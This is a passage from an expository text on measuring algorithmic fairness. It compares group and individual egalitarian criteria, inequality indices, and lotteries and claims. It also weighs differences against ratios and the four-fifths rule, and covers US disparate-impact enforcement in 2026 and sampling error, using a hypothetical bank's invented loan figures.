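For three groups, the range and the sum of the pairwise gaps rank systems the same way, because the sum is always twice the range, wherever the middle group lies. If the averages are 4, 5 and 8, the range is 4 and the gaps are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. With four groups, the two measures can disagree. Suppose the averages are 8, 8, 4 and 4 at one bank and 8, 6, 6 and 4 at another. The range is 4 at both, but the sum is 16 at the first bank and 12 at the second, where fewer pairs of groups are far apart. The sum also grows with the number of groups, so an auditor comparing systems with different numbers of groups should divide it by the number of pairs.

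The range is easier to explain, and it draws attention to the group that does worst. But it doesn't change if a third or fourth group falls to the same low level. Neither measure accounts for group size, so a group of 50 people counts as much as one of 5,000. That is reasonable if each group has a claim to equal treatment as a group, but less so if groups matter only because of the people in them.

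### Justice between individuals

Most egalitarian theories are about individuals. The disabled man in Sen's example needs help to get around, however mobile other disabled people are on average. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi define egalitarian justice as requiring the same utility for all equally deserving individuals, so they reject the common view that group fairness metrics express it mathematically. Rawls is a partial exception to this focus on individuals, because he illustrated one of his principles with the average prospects of social classes.

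Hertweck, Heitz and Loi call it a structural injustice when a system's mistakes fall more heavily on one group. They use the term more narrowly than the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, to mean only what an auditor can detect in a system's data. In their view, group metrics test for this kind of injustice. To find out how close the system comes to justice between individuals, an auditor needs another measure, such as the variance of utility among equally deserving people or the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

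They give two examples in which these measures disagree. In the first, a teacher marks the exams of students who all deserve a B, but is biased against a small group and gives its members a C. If 5 of the 100 students are in that group, the variance is under 0.05 squared grade points, so the marks look almost equal, even though the two groups' averages differ by a full grade.

In their other example, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. Equally deserving applicants get very different results, but no group has a better chance than another. The table applies the coin toss to the 1,400 people in the running example who would repay. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows how widely individual results are spread.

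| Invented figures, people who would repay | Average in A | Average in B | Utility gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's present decisions | 8.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| A coin toss | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The coin achieves a utility gap of zero by refusing half of all creditworthy applicants. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi treat how to balance the two measures as a moral question. One option they mention is to choose, from the systems that pass the group test, the one that is most just to individuals. If the only alternatives were the bank's present decisions and the coin, this rule would select the coin even though creditworthy applicants in both groups would do much worse, which is a good reason to tolerate a small gap.

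Their account also relies too much on group averages. A test meant to find out who bears the mistakes should not let one person's good luck cancel another's bad luck. Suppose that everyone in two groups should get 5 units. Everyone in the first group does, but in the second group half the people get 10 and half get nothing. Both averages are 5, even though all the mistakes are in the second group. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that groups with equal averages can differ systematically in this way. This cannot happen among people who would repay if they all have the same two weights, because only two results are then possible, and the average determines what share of people get each. A comparison of whole groups has four possible results, so an auditor should look at the full distribution.

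The right group test also depends on what justice between individuals requires. Sufficientarians think that everyone should have enough, and that inequality above that level does not matter. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi show that requiring each group's average to be high enough does not capture this view. Suppose people need more than 10 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 per cent have 10.2 units and the rest have none, so the average is 9.7. In another, 95 per cent have 9.8 units and the rest have 20, so the average is 10.3. Only the second group passes the test, even though 95 per cent of its members have too little food to survive.

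They propose comparing the share of each group that has enough. Let U′ be 1 for a person whose utility is above the threshold and 0 for anyone else. The condition is then E(U′ | A = 0) = E(U′ | A = 1), so sufficientarians also test for equality between groups, but in the share of people who have enough rather than in average utility. If having enough means not being left with a loss, 84 per cent of applicants in group A and 76 per cent in group B have enough. If it means having a loan that one can repay, the shares are 72 and 48 per cent. Equal shares do not guarantee justice, because two groups would also pass if only 1 per cent of people in each had enough.

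### Splitting inequality into two parts

Economists have indices that cover individuals and groups at once. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply a family of them, the generalised entropy indices, to algorithms. The version they use in their experiments is

I = (1/2n) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

where n is the number of people, bᵢ is person i's benefit and μ is the average benefit. This equals the variance divided by twice the square of the average, and it is zero when everyone benefits equally. The index is the sum of a part between groups, which is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average, and a part within groups.

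For the hypothetical bank, the variance of utility across all 2,000 applicants is 33.4, of which 1.7 is between the groups. The index requires non-negative benefits, so we add 5 to every weight before calculating it. This changes the value of the index but not the shares, which are about 5 per cent between groups and 95 per cent within them. Closing the utility gap of 2.64 would therefore leave most of the inequality between individuals in place.

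Much of that inequality may be justified, however, because it separates people who would repay from people who would not. Speicher and colleagues therefore measure benefit relative to what a person deserves. Someone who gets the decision they deserve has a benefit of 1, a creditworthy person whom the bank refuses has 0, and a person who gets a loan but would default has 2. By this measure, the average benefit is exactly 1 in both group A and group B, so inequality between the groups is zero. But the bank still refuses 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group B and only 10 per cent in group A. This difference does not affect the averages because each group has as many undeserved loans as undeserved refusals, and a loan that ends in default counts as a windfall. The extra mistakes in group B appear only as greater inequality within that group, 0.12 against 0.08 in group A.

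Speicher and colleagues also object that most fairness metrics ignore how large the groups are. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who could suffer a certain kind of error are in one group and 30 per cent in another. One algorithm makes the error for 80 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller, and a second algorithm does the reverse. The difference in error rates is 0.20 both times, but the between-group part of the index is 0.06 for the first algorithm and 0.04 for the second. The variance between the groups is the same, but the second algorithm makes fewer errors overall, which raises the average benefit in the index's denominator. The index therefore measures inequality relative to the average benefit, as well as taking group size into account.

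Dividing people into finer groups never reduces the part of total inequality that lies between groups, and if each person is a separate group, that part is the total. With a few broad groups, it may be only a small share. Speicher and colleagues prove that, at a given level of accuracy, minimising inequality between groups can produce more inequality overall than minimising the total would. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't imply that a bank always makes things worse by narrowing the gap between groups. But in experiments with data on incomes and on criminal defendants, they found that existing methods for removing inequality between groups could increase inequality within them, sometimes enough to make total inequality higher than with an ordinary algorithm.

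### Equal chances and equal results

Equal expected utility does not give people equal results, so egalitarians who accept it must think that equal prospects are worth something even when results are unequal. Economists and philosophers have debated this since the 1960s, mostly with examples of indivisible goods.

The economist John Harsanyi had argued that society should maximise a sum of people's expected utilities. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that this gives no reason to prefer a fair lottery. Segal gives a numerical example in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*. Two people need a kidney and there is only one. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the total is 1 whoever is chosen. If a coin decides, each has an expected utility of 0.5 and the total is still 1. Harsanyi's rule therefore ranks tossing the coin and simply choosing someone equally,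 but Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

Diamond's view conflicts with a principle that *Fairness and risk attitudes* calls State Dominance. Roughly, one option cannot be better than another if it is no better in any possible state of the world. However the coin lands, one person has a kidney and the other does not, which is no better than what society could have had without the coin. Someone who values the fair shake has to give up this principle, at least for social decisions. According to *Fairness and risk attitudes*, earlier work that relaxed the principle led to theories averse to inequality in people's expected good. The egalitarian criterion reflects the same kind of concern about inequality between groups.

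Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the coin toss changes the outcomes. If the loser suffers less from having lost fairly, the utilities are no longer 1 and 0, and the sum may favour the coin. This reply works if people care about fair treatment, but it fails if a lottery is fair whether or not anyone feels better for it. Another worry is that giving the kidney to the winner after the toss looks just like choosing someone outright, so fairness might seem to demand another toss. A natural answer is that no second toss is needed because the loser has already had a chance.

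*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) explains that the philosopher John Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have claims to one indivisible good, he thinks a lottery should give each a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. Other philosophers have called such weighted lotteries unacceptable. One reason to agree is that a person with a weak claim could win a medicine that somebody else needs far more. Wintein and Heilmann hold that theories with weighted lotteries either apply to few cases or face an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, while existing theories without them lead to paradoxes. They recommend methods that do not rely on chance, taken from apportionment theory, the mathematics of dividing things like parliamentary seats.

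Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when we can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. A supporter of the egalitarian criterion could likewise regard a utility gap as unfair and still accept it for the sake of a much greater benefit.

Even if Diamond is right about lotteries, this does not fully support comparing group averages. Suppose that 200 applicants, 100 from each group, are equally likely to repay, but the bank has money for only 100 loans. It could draw lots, or it could lend to the half whose surnames come first in the alphabet. If surnames are spread the same way in both groups, either method gives both groups the same expected utility. But only the lottery gives each applicant a chance. Under the alphabetical rule, someone called Zimmermann would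 be refused a loan however often the bank repeated the process.

Choosing borrowers by a credit score threshold is more sensible than choosing them by the alphabet, but it leaves just as little to chance for each individual. If a bank's threshold is 0.80, an applicant with a score of 0.79 has no prospect of a loan. Group B's true-positive rate of 0.80 is the chance of approval for someone who knows only that they belong to group B and would repay. It is not the chance that each creditworthy member had, because once the bank had their data, 480 of them were certain to be approved and 120 were certain to be refused.

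What a person knows also affects which metric they would want equalised. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call an algorithm "envy free" if nobody would rather belong to another group before being classified, and "prejudice free" if nobody would rather do so afterwards. They show that, with two possible decisions and preferences that do not depend on group membership, envy freeness corresponds under certain conditions to equalised odds, and prejudice freeness to predictive parity. The bank fails both tests. Before the decision, a creditworthy person would rather be in group A, where 90 per cent of such people are approved, than in group B, where 80 per cent are. After the decision, approval still indicates a different chance of repayment in each group, because 90 per cent of approved applicants repay in group A and 80 per cent in group B.

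### Choosing without knowing one's group

Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be, a situation that Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, apply this idea to groups. Someone behind the veil first learns which group they belong to and then everything else about themselves. Before learning either, they choose the system that maximises

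Σ p_g · φ(U_g),

where p_g is the share of people in group g and U_g is the group's expected utility. The function φ describes their attitude to risk. If it is a straight line, they care only about average utility, as Harsanyi did. If it flattens out as utility rises, a gain counts for more in a group that has less, so they are averse to inequality between groups.

Liang and Lu give an example in which no one who is averse to such inequality would choose a standard fairness metric. There are two groups of equal size. Most people in group 1 need a medical treatment, most people in group 0 do not, and a patient's group is the only thing anyone can observe about them. A correct decision is worth 1 to the patient and a wrong one 0. The table assumes that each group has 1,000 members, and that 800 people in group 1 and 200 in group 0 need treatment.

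| Rule | Correct decisions, group 1 | Correct decisions, group 0 | Treated among those who need it, group 1 | Treated among those who need it, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group 1 | 800 | 800 | 100% | 0% |
| Treat everyone | 800 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Treat a random half of each group | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Behind the veil, everyone would choose to treat only group 1, since no other rule gives either group a higher expected utility. But this rule violates statistical parity, true-positive parity, false-positive parity and equalised odds. Doctors can see only the group, so all four criteria require the same treatment rate in both groups. Whatever that rate is, only half of the 2,000 decisions are correct. Allowing a small difference between the groups' rates does not help, because the chosen rule treats everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2.

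Liang and Lu describe this as a conflict between two views of fairness, but it comes from the choice of whom to compare. Treating only group 1 gives both groups an expected utility of 0.8, so the rule satisfies the egalitarian criterion if everyone has the same claim. It fails only if we compare people with the same need, because the 200 people in group 0 who need treatment do not get it. Treating everyone equalises treatment among people with the same need but leaves a utility gap of 0.6 between the whole groups. The example is therefore an argument against using need as a claim differentiator when doctors cannot observe need, not against equality between groups.

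Liang and Lu prove more generally that for any of these four metrics, combined with any measure of accuracy, and for any person choosing behind the veil, there is some population in which the metrics and the person's preferences lead to different decisions. The result requires that people do not all prefer the same decision. The bank's customers meet this condition because would-be defaulters are better off without a loan, but they would not if a default counted as a benefit. The two approaches can still agree in some populations. For example, if most people in both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both.

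In their view, supporters of the standard metrics may still be right, but they need a justification that does not rely on the veil of ignorance. One possible justification is that untreated patients in group 0 can complain that they need treatment as much as the people in group 1 who get it. A choice these patients would have made without knowing who they were may not answer that complaint.

### Does justice require fairness between groups?

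That complaint rests on the idea behind fair equality of chances, that people who deserve the same should have the same prospects. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, argue that this idea creates a problem if we use only a theory of justice to choose the relevant groups. If only J justifies unequal treatment, every other feature seems morally arbitrary, and a fair procedure must treat people with the same J equally, on average, whatever their other features.

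Their example is a criminal trial. Innocent defendants deserve acquittal and guilty ones deserve conviction, so J is actual innocence, whether or not anyone can prove it. Suppose the procedure is deterministic, meaning that some set of facts X fully settles the verdict. X includes the evidence, and perhaps also a witness's manner or a judge's hunger. If the court makes mistakes, the verdict does not always match J. Typically, X leads to acquittal for some innocent people and to conviction for others. These two groups deserve the same treatment, but one is certain to be acquitted and the other convicted. They differ only in X, not in J, so the difference between them is morally arbitrary and the procedure is unfair.

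The argument applies to any imperfect deterministic procedure. The only procedures that are fair to every possible group are those that make no mistakes, treat everyone the same, or decide by chance. The hypothetical bank would not be fair to every group even if it had true-positive parity between groups A and B, because creditworthy people with scores below the threshold have an average utility of −1, while those above it average 10. This 11-unit gap is the largest possible among people who would repay.

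One objection is that a credit score is not arbitrary, since people with high scores are more likely to repay. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also be correlated with what people deserve, and most of us would still think it unfair to decide by sex. They are right that correlation is not enough to distinguish credit scores from sex. But their proof depends on letting the procedure's results define the groups, and someone can care about fairness between men and women without caring about fairness between people with high and low scores.

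Fairness between two particular groups is achievable, but a good deal of injustice can remain. In another of Cangiotti and Loi's examples, a court tries 2,000 guilty and 4,000 innocent men, and 500 guilty and 3,500 innocent women. It convicts 75 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent, regardless of sex, so equalised odds hold. But about 21 per cent of the men it convicts are innocent (400 of 1,900), compared with about 48 per cent of the women (350 of 725).

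Cangiotti and Loi prefer to look for a better account of which groups matter, one that does not count every feature other than J as arbitrary, rather than conclude that only injustice to individuals matters and that courts and banks should make as few mistakes as possible without considering groups. Other researchers have tried to specify which groups matter by proposing conditions such as social salience or a plausible causal role in inequality. These conditions would let an auditor compare women with men without also having to compare people just above the bank's threshold with people just below it. But whether a group meets them depends on how a society treats its members, which nobody can work out from a theory of who deserves a loan.

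## Measuring the gap by a difference or by a ratio

The hypothetical bank's applicants average 6.72 units in group A and 4.08 in group B. An auditor can subtract the lower average from the higher, which gives a utility gap of 2.64, or divide the lower by the higher, which gives a utility ratio of 0.61. Baumann and colleagues use the difference without explaining why, and mention the ratio only in a footnote as another possible metric. The choice can affect how unequal two groups appear and which of two systems appears worse.

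### Units and zero points

A utility matrix has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero. Suppose a second auditor uses a different scale and replaces every utility u with a + bu, where b is positive. The difference between the groups becomes

(a + bU_A) − (a + bU_B) = b(U_A − U_B),

and the ratio becomes

(a + bU_B) / (a + bU_A).

The constant a cancels out of the difference, but b remains. In the ratio, b cancels out only if a is zero. A difference is therefore meaningful only if people agree on the unit, and a ratio only if they agree on the zero. For example, 20 °C is ten degrees warmer than 10 °C but not twice as warm, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water.

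The table adds the same number to all four weights in the bank's matrix.

| Added to every weight | Group A | Group B | Difference | Lower divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.72 | 4.08 | 2.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 16.72 | 14.08 | 2.64 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 106.72 | 104.08 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| −5 | 1.72 | −0.92 | 2.64 | −0.53 |
| −10 | −3.28 | −5.92 | 2.64 | 1.80 |

If a regulator requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the bank fails with the original weights and passes once the auditor adds 10, although it makes the same decisions about the same people. An auditor could arrive at the passing ratio of 0.84 in good faith by treating bankruptcy as the natural zero and placing it ten units below a refusal.

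The last two rows show what happens with negative averages. If only one average is negative, the ratio is negative and has no useful meaning. If both are negative, dividing the lower by the higher gives more than 1, so any such system passes a test that only sets a minimum ratio. This already happens with the original weights, where people who would default average −2.0 in group A and −1.5 in group B.

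Baumann and colleagues' medical example has no positive values. It measures the results of a cancer drug in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health. A patient who takes the drug without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a patient with serious side effects −0.8. Suppose 50 per cent of the majority group take the drug without side effects, 10 per cent have serious side effects and 40 per cent go untreated, while the figures for the minority group are 20, 10 and 70 per cent. The averages are −0.24 and −0.36, and the lower divided by the higher is 1.5. If the hospital counts the health that patients keep, it adds 1 to every value. The averages become 0.76 and 0.64, and the ratio is 0.84. The difference is 0.12 either way, or about 44 days of healthy life per patient.

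Small changes can also move the ratio a lot when benefits and harms nearly cancel out. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people average 0.10 and 0.01 units, a ratio of 0.10. If the bank then lends to one more person in the second group and that person defaults, the group's average falls by 0.005 and the ratio halves.

### A unit for the difference

Dividing the gap by the range of the matrix (its highest weight minus its lowest) removes the need to agree on a unit. Doubling every weight doubles both the gap and the range, and adding 10 to every weight changes neither. The bank's weights run from −5 to 10, so the result is 2.64/15 = 0.176. Giving an extra 17.6 per cent of group A the best possible result instead of the worst would produce a gap of the same size.

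The weakness of this method is that the range depends on the most extreme weights. If a default counts −20 instead of −5, the gap grows from 2.64 to 3.24, but the range doubles to 30 and the result falls to 0.108. An auditor who took the harm of default more seriously would then report less inequality. It is safer to divide by a benefit readers can picture, such as the 11 units a creditworthy applicant gains from a loan compared with a refusal. The gap then equals 0.24 such loans per applicant, or 240 per 1,000 applicants. With the heavier penalty for default, this figure correctly rises to 0.29.

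### Absolute and relative inequality

Approval rates have a true zero and need no unit, yet differences and ratios can still disagree about them.

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 20 |
| 0.09 and 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.10 |

Suppose the bank cuts its lending in a recession and moves from the first row to the second. The difference shrinks, because the bank would now have to approve 40 more applicants per 1,000 in group B to match group A, down from 200. But the ratio gets worse, because an applicant in group B now has three fifths of the chance of approval that an applicant in group A has, down from three quarters.

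Two cases can have nearly the same difference but very different ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests an auditing method on US census data in which 30.4 per cent of men and 10.9 per cent of women earn more than 50,000 dollars. The difference is 0.195, almost the same as the bank's original 0.20, but the ratio is 0.36, compared with the bank's 0.75.

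Researchers often accept a difference of less than 0.1 between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes this threshold as a research convention with no legal force. An employer who hires 9 per cent of male applicants and no women at all would meet it. A minimum ratio of 0.8 between the rates would rule out that employer, but it would allow a bank to refuse 1 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, which the difference threshold would rule out.

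Economists have debated the same issue for incomes. In 1976, Serge-Christophe Kolm contrasted absolute measures of inequality, which stay the same when everyone gains the same amount, with relative measures, which stay the same when everyone gains the same percentage. Kolm recalled that France's general strike of 1968 ended with an agreement to raise all pay by the same percentage, which radicals thought had increased inequality. A rise of 13 per cent gives 130 francs to a worker on 1,000 and 1,300 francs to an executive on 10,000. Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist", and proposed "centrist" measures in between. The labels suit a growing economy better than a shrinking one. If everyone's income halves, an absolute measure shows less inequality, a conclusion the left would be unlikely to welcome.

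Kolm's radicals and their opponents disagreed only about values, because incomes have a true zero. People who compare utilities by a ratio have to agree on a zero before they can argue about values.

The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions, as they did for infant mortality in the United States between 1950 and 2000. In 1950, 43.9 of every 1,000 Black infants died before their first birthday, compared with 26.8 of every 1,000 white infants. By 2000 the rates were 14.1 and 5.7. The difference had halved, from 17.1 to 8.4 deaths per 1,000, but the ratio had risen from 1.6 to 2.5 because mortality fell proportionally faster among white infants. The difference is the better guide to how many additional Black infants die.

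Narla found a similar split in a model that flags US farm loans it predicts will default. A standard correction sets a separate threshold for each type of business so that the model flags all types equally often. The model flagged partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations before the correction and 1.04 times as often after it. Yet the difference between the most and least flagged types of business grew from 0.009 to 0.031, as the share flagged rose from about 2 per cent of every type to between 16 and 19 per cent. The ratio between the lowest and highest rates also improved, from 0.65 or less to about 0.84, so the two measures disagree even when both compare the most and least flagged types.

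The corrected model predicts default more than three times as often as default occurs. This may matter most to the farmers, but neither measure shows it. Narla acknowledges that part of the increase in predicted defaults may come from how the correction chooses thresholds. An auditor who published the rates themselves would make the problem obvious.

### Approvals or refusals

In the same 2,000 decisions, the bank approves group B 0.75 times as often as group A and refuses it twice as often. The ratio depends on whether the auditor compares approval rates or refusal rates, but the difference is 0.20 in both cases.

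Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that swapping "yes" and "no" generally changes the ratio. In one passage they mistakenly give the new ratio as the reciprocal of the old one, which would be 1/0.75 = 1.33 here. The refusal rates are 0.40 and 0.20, so the ratio is actually 2. The odds ratio does become its reciprocal when the outcomes are swapped. The odds of approval are 4 to 1 in group A and 1.5 to 1 in group B, so the odds ratio is 0.375 for approval and 1/0.375 = 2.67 for refusal. However, readers easily mistake 0.375 for the ratio of approval rates.

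The infant mortality figures are ambiguous in the same way. The ratio of Black to white infant survival rates moved closer to 1, from 0.982 to 0.992, while the ratio of death rates moved further from 1.

### Claims in proportion to their strength

Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength is a moral argument for ratios when claims differ. Suppose members of group B have claims twice as strong as members of group A. Group B should then average 8 units if group A averages 4, and 20 if group A averages 10. The ratio is 2 in both cases, while the difference grows from 4 to 10, so only a fixed ratio can express this requirement.

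The egalitarian criterion compares people whose claims are equal. For them, proportional satisfaction means equal satisfaction, so Broome's principle alone does not determine how to measure a shortfall.

It does suggest a useful zero, however. If creditworthy applicants have a claim to a loan, a refusal (−1) satisfies none of that claim and an approval (10) satisfies all of it. The averages of 8.9 and 7.8 are 90 and 80 per cent of the way from −1 to 10, and these percentages are also the bank's true-positive rates. Adding 10 to every weight does not change them, so the ratio of the percentages, 0.89, is meaningful, unlike the ratio of the raw averages.

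It remains open whether satisfying 90 per cent of group A's claims and 80 per cent of group B's is as unfair as satisfying 9 and 8 per cent, which have the same ratio. Someone who thinks, as Broome does, that fairness concerns only how people fare compared with others has some reason to say yes. Someone who counts the people who lose out will say no, because group B gets 100 fewer approvals than group A per 1,000 creditworthy applicants in the first case and 10 fewer in the second. Broome's principle supports using ratios to divide a benefit between people with unequal claims more clearly than it supports using them to measure inequality between people with equal claims.

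### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal test that uses a ratio is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. Under the text quoted in *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021), federal agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. A smaller disparity can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

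The rule is a rough screen within a body of law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. A worker who sues has to show a significant disparity and link it to a particular practice. The employer can reply that the practice serves a business need, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need equally well. Watkins and colleagues say that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning such a case. Regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

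Watkins and colleagues object to the way computer scientists turned this guideline into a "disparate impact" metric. The usual definition treats a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact itself instead of as evidence of it, and applies to any kind of decision. It also divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the guideline divides by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 80 per cent of a minority and 60 per cent of the majority, the guideline's ratio is 0.75, but the metric's is 1.33, which does not count as disparate impact.

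Software spread the threshold further. Watkins and colleagues surveyed fairness toolkits that users had downloaded at least 600,000 times by February 2022, and most of these toolkits suggested 0.8. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who looked for one there and then used 0.8 from another toolkit.

Wiśniewski and Biecek's package *fairmodels* requires ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 for five metrics by default, though users can change the limits. The same limits do not suit every metric. For example, the hypothetical bank's true-positive rates are 0.90 and 0.80, and its false-positive rates are 0.40 and 0.30. Both pairs differ by 0.10, but the first ratio is 0.89 and passes, while the second is 0.75 and fails. The first pair would also fail if the package compared the shares of creditworthy people the bank refuses, 0.10 and 0.20, instead of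 the shares it approves.

The choice between counting inclusion and exclusion can also be accidental. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) covers models that give each person a set of plausible labels instead of a single prediction. Its method lets users set a tolerance for either differences or ratios, but its version of the four-fifths rule, as printed, divides the rates at which the sets leave a label out. If the sets include "approve" for 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another, the ratio of inclusion is 0.98, but the ratio of exclusion is 0.50.

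New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. Barach notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. The law sets no pass mark. For tools that score applicants, the city compares the shares of each category that score above the median. An earlier draft of the rules would have divided average scores, making the result depend on where each vendor's scale begins.

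The four-fifths rule is an employment guideline, so it does not apply to the hypothetical bank. As Narla points out, US credit law prohibits discrimination in lending but does not adopt the rule.

### Enforcement in the United States in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In November 2025, the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, had issued a directive to close charges that alleged only disparate impact, following an executive order that April. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency cannot comply with the order while pursuing such claims over algorithmic hiring tools. It has removed website guidance that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact.

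In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), in Courthouse News, reports the office's objection that the guidelines allow liability for "disparate effects alone" and pressure employers to take race into account. The office thinks the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that reading, a selection ratio below 0.8 would prove little by itself. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

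The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, though the law firm Ogletree stresses that putting this plan on the agency's agenda does not change the law. The agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The National Law Review adds that the rule would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, though the law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.

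Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind these employment cases, still prohibits disparate impact. Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that an executive order cannot "unwrite" the statute, so workers can still sue. Private litigation over automated hiring also continues under other laws. Barach mentions an age discrimination case against the software company Workday, in which a court preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants.

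In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the legal question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. A selection ratio can be a reason to check this, but it can't show whether the tool meets that standard.

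### Sampling error

An auditor judging only how the bank treated its 2,000 applicants has no sampling error to account for. But if the auditor wants to predict how the same rule will affect future applicants, the 2,000 are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different averages.

Small samples exaggerate the absolute difference. If two groups have the same true average, their sample averages will still differ slightly, and the absolute value counts this as a gap whichever group happens to be ahead. The expected size of the spurious gap is about

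√(2/π) × SE ≈ 0.8 × SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference, the typical size of its chance variation. Utility has a standard deviation of 5.4 units in the bank's group A and 5.9 in group B. With 50 applicants per group, SE is √(5.4²/50 + 5.9²/50) = 1.13, so an auditor should expect a gap of about 0.9 units even if the rule treats the groups equally. With 1,000 per group, the figure is 0.2. Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. With four groups of 50, the expected distance between the highest and lowest averages is about 1.6 units. The bias almost disappears when the true gap is several times larger than SE, because chance then rarely reverses the order of the groups.

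In Narla's example from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, one model's error rates differed between racial groups by 1.000, the largest difference possible. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the difference to 0.296. Leaving small groups out makes the figure more reliable but leaves the system's effect on them unmeasured. It is better to pool several years of data or to say that there is too little evidence to judge.

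A ratio is unstable when its denominator is small. The brackets in the table show 95 per cent confidence intervals. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 per cent of samples.

| Approvals in A and B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 800 and 600 of 1,000 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.24) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.80) |
| 80 and 60 of 100 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.90) |
| 100 and 60 of 1,000 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.82) |
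| 10 and 6 of 100 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 1.59) |

With 10 approvals in group A and 6 in group B, the data are compatible with group B having anywhere from a quarter to one and a half times group A's chance of approval. If both groups had a true approval rate of 0.10, an auditor who sampled 100 people from each would find a ratio below 0.8 about 59 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 0.80, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

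The interval for a difference is the difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. For a ratio of two rates p_A and p_B in groups of n_A and n_B people, the usual method works with logarithms. It first calculates

s = √[(1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B)]

and then divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96s). The same approach works for average utilities if both are well above zero. For the bank, it gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.67 for the utility ratio, and the interval for the difference is 2.15 to 3.13.

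Vadlamani and colleagues allow a margin of 1/(n + 1) for a group of n people. For a group of 100, that is about 0.01, while the standard error of a 60 per cent approval rate in that group is about 0.05. Their margin applies to the average over many possible samples, so it cannot replace a confidence interval for a single audit.

Auditors should calculate the confidence interval for the signed difference, A minus B, before taking the absolute value. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the groups are equal. Auditors can conclude that the gap is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With a million applicants per group, approval rates of 50.0 and 49.8 per cent differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.996.

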